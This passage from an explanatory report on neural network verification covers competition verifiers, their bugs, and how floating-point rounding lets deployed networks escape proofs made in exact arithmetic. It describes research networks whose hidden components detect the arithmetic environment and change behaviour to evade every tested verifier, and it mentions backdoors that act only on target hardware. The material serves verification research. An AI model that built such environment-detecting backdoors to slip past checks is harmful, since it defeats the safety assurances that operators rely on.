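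SobolBox, another entry, runs the network on evenly spread sample inputs and searches around those with the most extreme outputs. It reports that a property holds if the outputs it found stay within the limits. Its developer calls such answers high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox settled every property on two benchmarks with two and four values per input, but only four of 100 on the indoor scenes, which have 5,376. Its sampling sequence also supports at most 21,201 values per input, too few for a 224 × 224 colour image. Unlike independent random draws, its samples provide no η or δ.

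Exact verifiers can also give wrong results because of bugs. The competition includes a set of problems with counterexamples hidden from standard attacks, and α,β-CROWN received one penalty on that set. In the main track, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties and nnenum received 58, for wrong results or missing counterexamples.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Even a verifier without bugs may prove a guarantee that does not apply to the deployed network, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds each result. With rounding, the order of additions can change the result. For example, in double-precision arithmetic with downward rounding, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The order can also vary between runs, and *TAO* (2025) lists the scheduling of parallel operations as one cause.

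*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that a verifier's bounds can be correct for a network's output in exact real arithmetic, yet the deployed network's output can fall outside them. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden components that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change the network's behaviour in a particular environment. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound these networks' outputs correctly.

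An honestly trained network has no such component, and rounding usually changes its scores only slightly, so the problem mostly affects inputs with a margin near zero. Under the VNN-COMP 2026 rules, the organisers rerun each counterexample with a fixed version of the software and check that the input meets the stated limits exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

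Sampling can avoid this gap if every draw uses the deployed program on the deployed hardware. The bound on p then applies to the network as it runs, including the effects of rounding. If the arithmetic varies randomly between runs, p is a probability over both the perturbation and that variation, provided the draws remain independent. DeepPAC and NNV's surrogate can also avoid the gap, because they measure their errors against the network's actual outputs. Methods that calculate bounds from the weights, such as PROVEN and probabilistic hulls, don't have this advantage.

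The test environment has to match the real one closely. Random draws on a laboratory server give no evidence about a backdoor that acts only on a car's processor. Even running 1,000 copies together may change the order of additions compared with processing one camera frame at a time. Szász and colleagues note that searching for adversarial examples on the deployed network is not sound because it can miss failures, and the same is true of random draws.
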